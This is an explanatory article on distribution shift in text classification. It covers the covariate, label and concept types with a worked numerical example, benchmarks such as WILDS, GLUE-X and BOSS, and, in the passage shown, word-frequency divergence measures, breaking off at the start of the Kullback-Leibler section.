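# Distribution shift in text classification: its types, how its size is measured, and how model performance falls as it grows

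## Distribution shift and its three basic types

Text classification assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter sorts e-mail into wanted and unwanted, a sentiment classifier sorts product reviews into positive and negative, and a toxicity classifier flags comments that moderators may want to remove. A classifier learns from labeled texts and then labels new ones. Distribution shift is a difference in statistical distribution between the texts it learned from and the texts it later labels.

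A common way to build a text classifier is to take a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give BERT as their example of a model suited to classification, one that turns text into numerical representations and does not write new text. Developers fine-tune the model on labelled examples from the source distribution, or source, and test or use it on texts from the target distribution, or target. Pretraining text has its own distribution, which Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, distinguish from the other two. Below, "source" never refers to the pretraining distribution.

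For decades researchers tested classifiers by randomly splitting one labelled collection into a training part and a test part, so source and target matched by construction. Progress on such tests was fast. Hupkes and colleagues recall that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to more than 90 within a year. Outside such tests, source and target often differ. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), describe a spam filter that took a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed. Deploying a model can also change the data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a lender whose model links Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants who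 wear sneakers have a reason to switch to Oxfords.

### Two factorisations and three definitions

The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of drawing a text x together with its label y, and distribution shift occurs whenever p(x,y) differs between source and target. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, points out that this definition is broad enough to include a target in which the probabilities of the two labels are swapped for every text, so that the source and target tasks contradict each other. Transferring anything from source to target therefore requires assuming that some part of the joint distribution is unchanged.

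The rules of probability offer two ways of taking it apart:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of texts regardless of label, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the text. In the other factorization, p(y) is the share of each label regardless of text, and p(x|y) is the distribution of texts within one label, such as positive reviews. Both products give the same joint distribution. The types of shift differ in which of these four distributions change and which stay the same.

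Covariate shift means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of Twitter, which raised the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. A system that classifies tweets about a politician as favourable or unfavourable then receives longer texts, but a given text still expresses the same opinion.

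Label shift means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, if the politician loses support, unfavourable tweets become more frequent, but supporters and critics each write the same way as before.

Concept shift means that p(y|x) changes because the same text would now receive a different label. The strict definition also holds p(x) fixed. González and colleagues mention a changed labelling threshold as one cause. For example, if a shop stops counting four-star reviews as positive, the labels of those reviews change but their text stays the same. They adopt the strict definition because, if p(x) changed as well, none of the four ingredients would need to stay the same, and the problem would be essentially unlearnable from source data.

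### A worked example

A simple example is a classifier whose only input is whether a product review contains a certain word. The input x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, and the label y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. In the source, half the reviews contain the word (p(x=1) = 0.5). Positive reviews make up 80 per cent of those with the word (p(y=1|x=1) = 0.8) and 40 per cent of those without it (p(y=1|x=0) = 0.4). The classifier predicts "positive" exactly when x=1, which is the most accurate rule possible in the source using this feature alone.

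Positive reviews that contain the word make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the source, and negative reviews without it make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The classifier is right on both groups and wrong on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70.

Now let the source shift in three separate ways, always with the same classifier:

- Covariate shift: the word becomes rarer, p(x=1) = 0.2, and p(y|x) stays as it was.
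- Label shift: positive reviews fall from 0.6 of the total to 0.3, and p(x|y) stays as it was. In the source two thirds of positive reviews contain the word (0.40 of 0.60) and a quarter of negative ones do (0.10 of 0.40), so the new table has 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.20 in its first cell and 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.175 in its second.
- Concept shift: reviews with the word are now mostly negative, p(y=1|x=1) = 0.2, and everything else in the factorisation p(x)p(y|x) stays as it was.

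| Joint probability | Source | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, positive (classifier right) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Word, negative (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.175 | 0.40 |
| No word, positive (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No word, negative (right) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.525 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.725 | 0.40 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The four differences are 0.24, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18 for the covariate shift, 0.20, 0.075, 0.10 and 0.225 for the label shift, and 0.30, 0.30, 0 and 0 for the concept shift. Each set sums to 0.60, so all three targets are at a distance of 0.30 from the source. Yet accuracy falls by 0.06 under the covariate shift, rises by 0.025 under the label shift and falls by 0.30 under the concept shift.

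Accuracy rises under the label shift because the classifier recognises three quarters of negative reviews but only two thirds of positive ones, and negative reviews have become more common. It falls under the covariate shift because more reviews now lack the word, and the classifier is right on 60 per cent of those, compared with 80 per cent of reviews that contain it. Under the concept shift, the mix of texts stays the same, but some predictions that used to be correct are now wrong.

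Total variation does set a limit on the damage. Accuracy is the sum of the probabilities in the cells where the classifier is right. Since the probabilities add up to one both before and after the shift, whatever some cells gain other cells must lose, and the total variation distance is exactly the amount that moves. Accuracy falls furthest if all of it leaves "right" cells and lands in "wrong" ones, and rises furthest if all of it goes the other way. Hence, for any classifier whose predictions stay fixed,

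|accuracy in target − accuracy in source| ≤ total variation distance.

The concept shift reaches the limit because all 0.30 moves from a correct cell to an incorrect one. The correct cells lose 0.24 and gain 0.18 under the covariate shift, and lose 0.20 and gain 0.225 under the label shift, so in both cases the movements largely cancel.

With four cells the limit is informative, but with real text it seldom is. Michel notes that total variation generally yields vacuous bounds. Two bodies of text on different subjects have almost no whole documents in common, so the distance between them is close to 1. The bound then guarantees only that accuracy will change by no more than about 100 percentage points, which is always true. Measures for text therefore have to compare something coarser than whole documents.

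### What the marginals reveal

Someone who has only unlabelled texts from the target can observe only p(x). The next table shows what they would find and the quantities they could not observe.

| | Source | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x=1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| p(y=1) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| p(y=1) given x=1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.20 |
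| p(y=1) given x=0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| p(x=1) given y=1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| p(x=1) given y=0 | 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.25 | 0.571 |

The share of reviews with the word changes by 0.30 under the covariate shift, by 0.125 under the label shift and not at all under the concept shift. No comparison of unlabelled texts can detect the concept shift, the most harmful of the three, because under the strict definition p(x) is identical in source and target.

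Even when p(x) changes, unlabelled data may not show which type of shift has occurred or whether accuracy has risen or fallen. For instance, the word might appear in 37.5 per cent of new reviews. If this is the label shift in the example, accuracy has risen to 0.725. If it is a covariate shift, with p(y|x) the same as in the source, accuracy has fallen to 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.675.

A change in the share of positive reviews does not prove label shift either, a point that González and colleagues also stress. Here, the covariate shift lowers p(y=1) from 0.60 to 0.48 because the word associated with positive reviews becomes less common, even though the labelling has not changed. Label shift and concept shift both give a p(y=1) of 0.30 in this example, so the label share cannot distinguish between them.

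In the p(y|x) rows, the probability that a review with the word is positive drops from 0.80 to 0.533 under label shift, even though what counts as a positive review has not changed. This follows from Bayes' rule: if negative reviews become more common overall, they also become more common among the reviews that share a given feature. The definition of concept shift above contains the word "because" to exclude this case. In the concept-shift target, what counts as positive has changed, so reviews that would have counted as positive now count as negative.

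The types can also overlap. González and colleagues construct a case in which positive and negative examples never share a value of x, so x determines the label. A change in p(y) then changes neither p(x|y) nor p(y|x), which satisfies the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. They remove the ambiguity by requiring p(x|y) to change in covariate shift. For text, the overlap matters most where labels are nearly unambiguous, and it makes little difference there which name is used.

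### Which assumption suits which task

The marginals do not identify the type of shift, so people usually argue for a type based on how the labels came about. If the text causes the label, covariate shift is the more natural assumption, because the mechanism that produces labels from texts can stay the same while the texts change. If the label causes the text, label shift is more natural. Michel gives the example of diagnosing an illness from its symptoms. An epidemic makes the illness more common but does not change the symptoms of those who have it.

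Both causal directions occur in text classification. A toxicity label typically comes from an annotator who has read the comment, so the comment precedes the label. If a forum attracts new users who discuss new topics, annotators have no obvious reason to judge any particular comment differently. Star ratings work the other way round, because the buyer's satisfaction or dissatisfaction produces both the stars and the words of the review.

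Even then, label shift is a strong assumption. Suppose negative reviews consist of complaints about quality and complaints about delivery, and a strike doubles the complaints about delivery. The share of negative reviews rises, but a larger portion of them are now about delivery, so p(x|y) changes too. González and colleagues call this pattern local covariate shift and note that it would reduce to label shift if the hidden subclasses had their own labels. They concede that a constant p(x|y) is hard to achieve or verify in practice.

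The experiments by González and colleagues show how much the type of shift depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. They use one crawl of Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's star rating as the label. To produce label shift, they sample at random within each class to reach a chosen share of positives. To produce covariate shift, they vary the ratio of book reviews to electronics reviews while keeping the share of positives within each category fixed. The second procedure relies on the premise that a given text is equally likely to be positive whichever category it comes from, which is not true of every text. Hupkes and colleagues point to the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. The premise is safer for long texts that make their subject clear, and González and colleagues discarded reviews of fewer than 200 characters.

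The mascara example also suggests a remedy, which is to tag each text with its product category. The same phrase with a software tag and with a mascara tag then counts as two different inputs, each with a stable label. The concept shift becomes a covariate shift, or disappears if the source contains both tags. Some concept shifts are therefore caused by missing context. Michel cites a 1996 paper by Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat, who attributed such changes to an unknown context, and gives the example of words such as "queer", which can be an insult from an outsider and an ordinary self-description within the community. Even human annotators find it hard to judge a comment containing such a word without knowing the speaker. Other concept shifts can't be fixed this way. For example, when a platform rewrites its rules on abuse, no tag in the old data records how annotators would have applied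 the new rules.

### Where the division came from, and a clash of names

The three types come from more than one source. Michel credits covariate shift to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who proposed weighting each source example by the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the source. In the worked example, reviews with the word would get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and reviews without it 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The method needs no target labels, but it is valid only if p(y|x) has stayed the same, which helps explain why that assumption has a name.

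Amos Storkey presented covariate shift alongside other kinds of change in *When Training and Test Distributions are Different* (Storkey, 2007), a talk at the 2006 workshops of the machine-learning conference NIPS. The talk's subject became the opening chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The chapter leaves out concept shift and lists six types: simple covariate shift, prior probability shift (also called label shift), sample selection bias, imbalanced data, domain shift and source component shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) then tried to unify the vocabulary in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, which later authors commonly cite for the names of the three types.

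The attempt to unify the terminology had limited success. For label shift alone, González and colleagues list "prior probability shift", "target shift", "class-prior change", "global drift" and several more. A more serious problem than these synonyms is that the same name can have two meanings. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays fixed, and remark that others call this concept shift.

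| What changes | What stays | Name used below | González and colleagues | Hupkes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x) | p(y) given x | covariate shift | covariate shift | covariate shift |
| p(y) | p(x) given y | label shift | prior probability shift | usually full shift |
| p(y) given x | p(x) | concept shift | concept shift | label shift |

The difference arises because the taxonomy by Hupkes and colleagues uses only the factorisation into p(x) and p(y|x), so it has no separate category for a change in p(y) with p(x|y) held constant. The label shift in the worked example changes both p(x) and p(y|x), so their scheme classes it as a "full shift". Their own remarks on label shift do not refer to a changed share of positive reviews.

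From here on, label shift means a change in p(y) with p(x|y) constant, as it does in Michel and in the recent survey by Yang and colleagues. Concept shift means that the same text would receive a different label. Yang and colleagues define concept shift more loosely, as any change in p(y|x), but that definition would also include every label shift with overlapping classes.

Shifts between real collections rarely belong to only one type. In the Amazon data of González and colleagues, 58 per cent of book reviews have five stars, compared with 46 per cent of electronics reviews, so moving from books to electronics changes the label shares as well as the vocabulary. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers commonly assume that a change of domain (the body of text under study) is a covariate shift. They follow this convention in their own review when the task stays the same, but acknowledge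 in a footnote that such a change may also alter the labels that the same text receives.

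## The shifts that text benchmarks contain

To test a classifier under distribution shift, researchers usually take two existing collections with the same labels, train on one and test on the other. They seldom choose which of p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) will change, because that depends on who wrote the texts, how the collectors sampled them and how the labels were produced. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) divide these natural shifts into two kinds. Differences in genre include differences in author, annotator, audience and data source. Differences in sub-population occur within one kind of text, for example between reviews of shoes and reviews of women's clothing. The survey treats both as covariate shift. In most benchmarks p(x) does change, but other parts of the distribution change too.

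### Product categories and platforms

The smallest shift is from one product category to another on the same site. It changes p(y) as well as the vocabulary. In the Amazon reviews of González and colleagues, 82 per cent of book reviews are positive, compared with 70 per cent of electronics reviews, when four and five stars count as positive, one and two count as negative, and three-star reviews are excluded. The labelling changes less, apart from phrases like "it doesn't run", because buyers in both categories use the same five-star scale.

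A change of platform can also alter who writes, at what length and for whom. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on three sentiment datasets in turn. SST-2 and IMDb both consist of film reviews, but those in IMDb are much longer. Yelp holds reviews of businesses such as restaurants. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

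| Trained on | Tested on SST-2 | Tested on IMDb | Tested on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
| IMDb | 89.2 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| Yelp | 88.9 | 93.2 | 98.2 |

Subject matter does not explain these losses well. The model trained on IMDb lost 0.1 points on reviews of restaurants and other businesses but 6.3 points on SST-2, which is also about films. The change in performance also depends on the direction of the shift. The model trained on SST-2 gained 0.6 points on Yelp, while the model trained on Yelp lost 9.3 points on SST-2. SST-2 seems to be the harder set, since even the model trained on it reached only 93.8 per cent there.

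### Genres

In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The MultiNLI dataset, or MNLI, applies these three labels to text from ten genres. A split by genre therefore changes p(x) but should change p(y|x) little, which makes it one of the closer natural approximations to covariate shift. The proportions of the labels need not vary with genre either, because annotators wrote hypotheses to fit a label. Li and colleagues write that annotators often produced contradictions by negating the premise, so models learned to treat "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction.

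Much of this stability disappears when the target is a different inference dataset. SNLI takes its text from image captions but uses the same three labels. RTE has only two, entailment and non-entailment, so Arora and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" when they compared it with the others. If the three labels were equally common, merging makes two thirds of the examples non-entailment, so the merger alone can change p(y). Their model trained on SNLI was 90.1 per cent accurate on SNLI, 77.9 per cent on MNLI and 67.5 per cent on RTE. A model trained on RTE was more accurate on SNLI (82.0 per cent) than on RTE itself (75.1 per cent).

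### Subgroups within one collection

Subgroup benchmarks keep the platform and the labelling rules fixed and measure a classifier's performance on one part of the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of benchmarks for shifts that arise in real use, includes a toxicity task built on comments from the Civil Comments platform. Training and test comments come from different articles. The task measures performance separately on comments that mention each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A comment can mention several, so the groups overlap. The design targets classifiers' known tendency to learn to associate toxicity with the mere mention of certain groups.

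Moving from all comments to one group changes p(x) and may also change p(y), the share of toxic comments. Koh and colleagues compute the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches and the share of harmless ones that it passes, and report the lowest of these rates across the groups. Each rate is computed within one class, so it depends on p(x|y) and not on p(y). In the worked example, the label shift changes the accuracy but neither of these rates.

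The Amazon task in WILDS splits reviews by reviewer. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), the training set has about a million reviews from 5,008 reviewers, and the test set has about 100,000 from another 1,334. The score is the accuracy at the tenth percentile of reviewers, so it reflects performance on reviewers for whom the classifier does badly. The label is the exact number of stars, and a generous reviewer and a strict one may give different stars for the same words. The split therefore probably contains concept shift as well as a change in vocabulary.

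### Another dataset for the same task

The broadest benchmarks pair whole datasets as source and target. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes its training data from eight GLUE tasks and uses 15 other datasets as targets. Models get no target data, labelled or unlabelled, before the test. For sentiment, the source is SST-2 and the targets are IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the shopping site Flipkart. For inference, the source is MNLI and the targets are SNLI, SICK, and the part of MNLI's test data from genres absent from its training data.

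A target only had to have the same label types as the source. The classifier's outputs therefore make sense on the target, but the same text would not necessarily get the same label in both. CoLA, for example, asks whether English text is grammatically acceptable. For its target, Yang, Zhang and colleagues took 304,277 examples from school English exams, and labelled gap-filling questions acceptable if they were completed with the right answer and unacceptable otherwise. One item labelled unacceptable is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." An examiner rejects this because the reply contradicts itself, not because it is ungrammatical. For the textual-similarity task, they changed the labels, rounding SICK's fractional scores to whole numbers from 0 to 4.

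Their headline figure is an average relative decay of 20.05 per cent. Over the 19 fine-tuned models in their main table, the average score fell from about 84 to about 67, a loss of 17 points, or a fifth of the original score. The loss varies widely between tasks. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 97.25 to 94.67 on sentiment but from 74.33 to 37.85 on CoLA (where the score is a correlation coefficient times 100, not an accuracy). Other models lost between roughly half and four fifths of their CoLA score. For ELECTRA-large, the exam questions alone account for almost a third of the average loss over eight tasks.

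Yang, Zhang and colleagues also had people label 1,000 examples from each target set after reading instructions and a few examples from the source. Human scores averaged 80.14 on the targets and 87.10 on the source tasks, though a footnote marks the figures for three tasks as provisional. Since people also scored about seven points lower on the targets, some of the models' loss probably comes from harder texts or different labelling rules.

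| Benchmark design | p(x) | p(y) | p(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product category (Amazon) | changes | changes | mostly the same |
| Platform (IMDb, Yelp) | changes | depends on sampling | may change |
| Genre (within MNLI) | changes | little reason to change | mostly the same |
| Subgroup (CivilComments) | changes | may change, but the scoring removes it | mostly the same |
| Reviewer (Amazon in WILDS) | changes | may change | probably changes |
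| Another dataset (GLUE-X, BOSS) | changes | usually changes | often changes |

### How BOSS chose its target sets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that the shifts in earlier studies were commonly too easy to test robustness properly. Some of the sentiment results above fit that criticism. The paper introduces BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets for five tasks. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large, diverse source set and three target sets. Amazon reviews are the source for sentiment and MNLI for inference. Two of the tasks, finding names in a text and extracting answers from it, are not text classification in the sense used here.

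According to the instructions that accompany their code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Yuan and colleagues select datasets in three steps. They first pick the source datasets by origin and size. They then use SimCSE, a model that gives sentences of similar meaning similar embeddings (the vectors a neural network uses to represent text), to measure how similar each pair of datasets is. They look for targets with low similarity to the source. Finally, they fine-tune an ordinary model on the source, test it on the candidates and prefer those on which it does much worse.

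The last step selects datasets by their drop in performance, which makes BOSS a demanding test but an unrepresentative sample of shifts. Suppose the candidates were the three targets in the worked example, which are all equally far from the source. Their average loss of accuracy is about 0.11, but keeping only the target with the largest drop would give a loss of 0.30, nearly three times as much. Selecting real datasets by their drop inflates the reported loss in the same way. Chance inflates it further, because a candidate is more likely to be selected if its measured result happens to be unusually bad. A fresh sample from that dataset would, on average, show a somewhat smaller drop.

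Choosing targets by how much performance drops also favours certain kinds of target, such as the concept shift in the example. Among real candidates, it tends to pick those with difficult texts, noisy labels or unfamiliar annotation rules, because all of these lower the baseline's score. *Robustness in Large Language Models* describes DynaSent, a sentiment dataset in this group, as built with adversarial methods meant to produce examples that standard sentiment models misclassify. A large drop on DynaSent is therefore partly intended.

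The selection discards targets that are far from the source but harmless, and targets that are close to it but harmful. The remaining targets are therefore unsuitable for estimating how the performance loss usually grows with distance. They are better suited to comparing training methods, because an easy target would leave little room for improvement.

### What balancing the classes removes

An experimenter can remove one difference between two datasets by sampling each of them so that every class is equally common. This makes p(y) identical, and it is often described as isolating the change in the texts. The worked example shows that it does something slightly different. After balancing, its four distributions look like this:

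| After balancing | Source | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(y=1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p(y=1) given x=1 | 0.727 | 0.813 | 0.727 | 0.368 |
| p(y=1) given x=0 | 0.308 | 0.419 | 0.308 | 0.609 |
| Accuracy | 0.708 | 0.628 | 0.708 | 0.381 |

The label shift is gone, so it no longer affects accuracy. The concept shift remains, and the loss it causes rises slightly, from 0.30 to 0.327.

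After balancing, the example is no longer a covariate shift, because p(y|x) differs between source and target. Before balancing, a review with the word was positive with probability 0.80 in both. The positive share was 0.60 in the source and 0.48 in the target, so balancing discards positive reviews from the source and negative reviews from the target. The probability therefore falls to 0.727 in the source and rises to 0.813 in the target. A benchmark with balanced classes has no differences in class share, but p(y|x) may still differ between source and target. It also leaves out the class shares that the classifier would meet in use.

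### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues divide shifts differently, according to which features of a text change. To find out which methods can detect texts from outside the source distribution, they split a text's features into two parts. Background features φ_b have the same distribution whatever the label, p(φ_b|y) = p(φ_b), while the distribution of semantic features φ_s depends on the label, p(φ_s|y) ≠ p(φ_s). A background shift mainly changes φ_b, and a semantic shift mainly changes φ_s. Moving from film reviews on IMDb to book reviews on Goodreads is a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" while "best" and "beautifully" still signal approval. A flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers faces a semantic shift, because the request belongs to a class the system never learned.

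The division overlaps with the three types but does not match them. If the two sets of features are independent, also within each class, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) ∝ p(φ_s|y) p(y),

and the background features cancel out. A change in φ_b alone then leaves p(y|x) and p(y) as they were. Background shift is thus a special case of covariate shift, in which the changed features carry no information about the label. A perfect classifier would lose nothing.

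The converse does not hold. The word in the worked example is associated with positive reviews, so it is a semantic feature. When it becomes rarer, the result is a covariate shift in the earlier terms and a semantic shift in these terms. The label shift in the example also changes the word's frequency, so it too counts as semantic. The standard case of semantic shift, the appearance of a new class, resembles an extreme label shift in which a class's share rises from zero. Strict concept shift does not fit the scheme, since it changes neither p(φ_b) nor p(φ_s).

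Arora and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of shift often occur together, so they classify a pair of datasets by the more prominent one. They put the pairs involving RTE under background shift even though the number of labels differs. The Amazon figures also suggest that real features do not fit the definition cleanly. In a pool of book and electronics reviews, a text about a book is more likely to be positive, so the word "book" is not independent of the label.

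To change one kind of feature at a time, they made two controlled series:

- For background shift, they appended unrelated text to SST-2 examples. In the source this text came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and in the target from Civil Comments. They varied its length from 25 to 200 words, so that a growing part of each example differed between source and target.
- For semantic shift, they took news items from HuffPost, began with the 40 most frequent classes in the source and moved classes to the target ten at a time.

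They then compared two detectors. One uses a language model's perplexity, which is high when a text is unlike those the model trained on, and the other uses the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Perplexity detected the background shift better as the appended text grew longer, and confidence detected the semantic shift better as more classes moved. Results were similar on uncontrolled pairs of datasets. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, perplexity scored 98.7 at separating Yelp reviews from SST-2, while confidence scored 57.5. Yet the classifier's accuracy rose by 0.6 points on this pair, so an easily detected shift can be harmless.

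Neither series perfectly isolates the shift. Online comments express opinions, so the appended text may carry sentiment unrelated to the label. Removing ten more classes from the source at each step leaves the classifier fewer labels to choose between, so the task changes along with the shift.

### Shifts made to order

The most thorough attempt to produce each type separately is that of González and colleagues. They study quantification, which means estimating the share of positive texts in a sample, not labelling each text correctly. They split covariate shift into several forms and fix what happens to all four distributions:

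| Type | p(x) | p(y) | p(x given y) | p(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Pure covariate shift | changes | same | changes | same |
| Mixed covariate shift | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Local covariate shift | changes | changes | changes | same, except in extreme cases |
| Concept shift | same | changes | changes | changes |

Every experiment uses Amazon reviews of books and electronics. The researchers split the reviews into a training pool and a test pool, then train a logistic regression on weighted word counts from 5,000 reviews in the training pool. They apply the model to 50 samples from the test pool for each setting, usually of 500 reviews each, and repeat the procedure ten times. For each type of shift, they draw the reviews differently.

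**Label shift.** The data combine the two categories and exclude three-star reviews. The share of positives ranges from 2 to 98 per cent across training sets and from 0 to 100 per cent across test samples, with reviews chosen at random within each class. The degree of shift is the difference between the training and test shares.

**Pure and mixed covariate shift.** The share of positives is fixed at 25, 50 or 75 per cent, the same for books as for electronics. The proportion of books varies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, separately in the training and test data. The degree of shift is the difference between these two proportions. The shift is pure if the training and test data have the same share of positives, and mixed if they don't.

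**Local covariate shift.** Half the training reviews are positive, and books supply two thirds of the positives and one third of the negatives. The test samples differ only in the number of positive book reviews, which ranges from none to about 667. As that number rises, the share of positives grows from 25 to 75 per cent and the sample grows from about 333 reviews to 1,000. The degree of shift is the change in the share of positives.

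**Concept shift.** The data contain equal numbers of reviews with one, two, three, four and five stars. A cut point of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 stars separates negative from positive reviews, and it is set independently for the training and test data. The degree of shift is the difference between the two cut points, which ranges from −3 to 3.

The simplest of the methods they test is classify-and-count, which labels every text and reports the share that came out positive. Its average absolute error rose with the degree of shift, but at very different speeds. For the pure covariate shift below, half the reviews are positive throughout:

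| Degree of shift | Label shift | Covariate shift towards books | Covariate shift towards electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.107 | 0.070 |

The degrees of shift can be roughly compared, because each corresponds to a total variation distance between joint distributions. For label shift, the distance equals the difference in the share of positives. For pure covariate shift, it is at most the difference in the proportion of books, and very close to it, because a book review and an electronics review almost never have identical text. Moving the cut point one step relabels a fifth of the reviews, which gives a distance of 0.2. At a distance of 0.4, the error was about 0.13 under label shift and 0.018 under pure covariate shift.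 The comparison is imperfect because the label-shift figures include training sets with very unbalanced classes, but the gap is much too large for that to explain all of it.

In the mixed and local cases, a larger shift sometimes produced a smaller error. With half the training reviews positive and a quarter of the test reviews positive, classify-and-count was off by 0.077 when the proportion of books stayed the same, but by 0.029 when training used only electronics and testing used only books. The classifier overcounts positives when they become scarce, but one trained on electronics misses positive book reviews, so the two errors partly cancel. González and colleagues found a similar cancellation under local covariate shift. Under concept shift, the errors grew with the distance between the cut points. The method overestimated the share of positives when the test data had the stricter definition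 of "positive".

These errors don't translate directly into accuracy. In the worked example, the classify-and-count estimate is the share of reviews that contain the word. Under the covariate shift, the estimate is 0.20 when the true value is 0.48, an error of 0.28. Under the concept shift, it is 0.50 when the true value is 0.30, an error of 0.20. The covariate shift produces the larger error, but the concept shift lowers accuracy far more. Word counts and logistic regression also differ considerably from fine-tuned models, so the figures are better evidence about the types of shift than about how much performance a current classifier would lose.

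### What controlled and natural shifts can each establish

Controlling the shift lets an experimenter attribute a rise in error to a single cause, such as a change in the share of positives. The experimenter can also increase the shift in equal steps and repeat each step hundreds of times, whereas a pair of natural datasets gives a single result. It is less certain for some types of shift that nothing else has changed. Random sampling within each class keeps p(x|y) fixed by construction, and moving a cut point leaves the texts unchanged, but the covariate protocol depends on the premise, discussed earlier, that a text's category does not affect its label.

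Controlled experiments cannot show which shifts occur in practice or how large they are. Critics cited by González and colleagues have called the artificial class shares in these experiments implausible, and a test sample containing only positive reviews is indeed an odd case to prepare for. The alternative is to use dated texts, in which class shares change naturally over time. But such collections are rare, often yield too few samples for firm conclusions, and sometimes contain only small shifts.

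Natural pairs also preserve combinations of shifts that an experimenter might not think to build, such as a new subject that comes with different authors and stricter labels. However, a single score combines the effects of all these shifts. ELECTRA-large lost 36 points between CoLA and the exam questions, but the score alone does not show how much of that loss comes from unfamiliar sentences and how much from the examiners' criteria for a correct answer.

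## Comparing two corpora by their words and sentence patterns

The simplest measures of shift compare how often each word appears in each corpus (a collection of texts). They compare words rather than whole documents because two collections of reviews seldom have a document in common but share thousands of words. These measures don't use labels, so they can only detect a change in p(x).

### From a corpus to a distribution

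A program splits the texts into words, counts each word over the whole corpus and divides each count by the total number of words. The result is the probability that a word drawn at random from the corpus is, say, "battery". Kilgarriff, in *Using Word Frequency Lists to Measure Corpus Homogeneity and Similarity between Corpora*, defends word frequency lists partly because they take little effort to produce and are reproducible. Two teams that agree on details such as how to treat hyphens will produce almost the same list, whereas counts of grammatical constructions depend on disputed definitions and on software that makes mistakes.

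Researchers must first decide whether to keep stop words, such as "the" and "of", which are common in almost any text. Removing them makes differences in subject stand out but discards evidence about style. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, point out that the most frequent words work best for identifying authors.

The vocabulary usually needs a limit too, because most of the distinct words in a corpus are rare and their measured frequencies are unreliable. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) removed stop words and kept the 10,000 most frequent words across its corpora. This kind of limit also drops new product names and other rare words that might reveal a change of subject.

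Even a word that is frequent in one corpus may be missing from the other. Smoothing gives the missing word a small probability, for example by adding one to every count before computing probabilities. Smoothing matters more for some divergences than for others.

### Kullback-Leibler, Rényi and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Suppose the source consists of book reviews and the target of electronics reviews, and the vocabulary has only three words:

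| | battery | price | story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, Q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Target, P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The Kullback-Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of how much more frequent each word is in the target than in the source, and averages it over the words of the target:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) / Q(w)]

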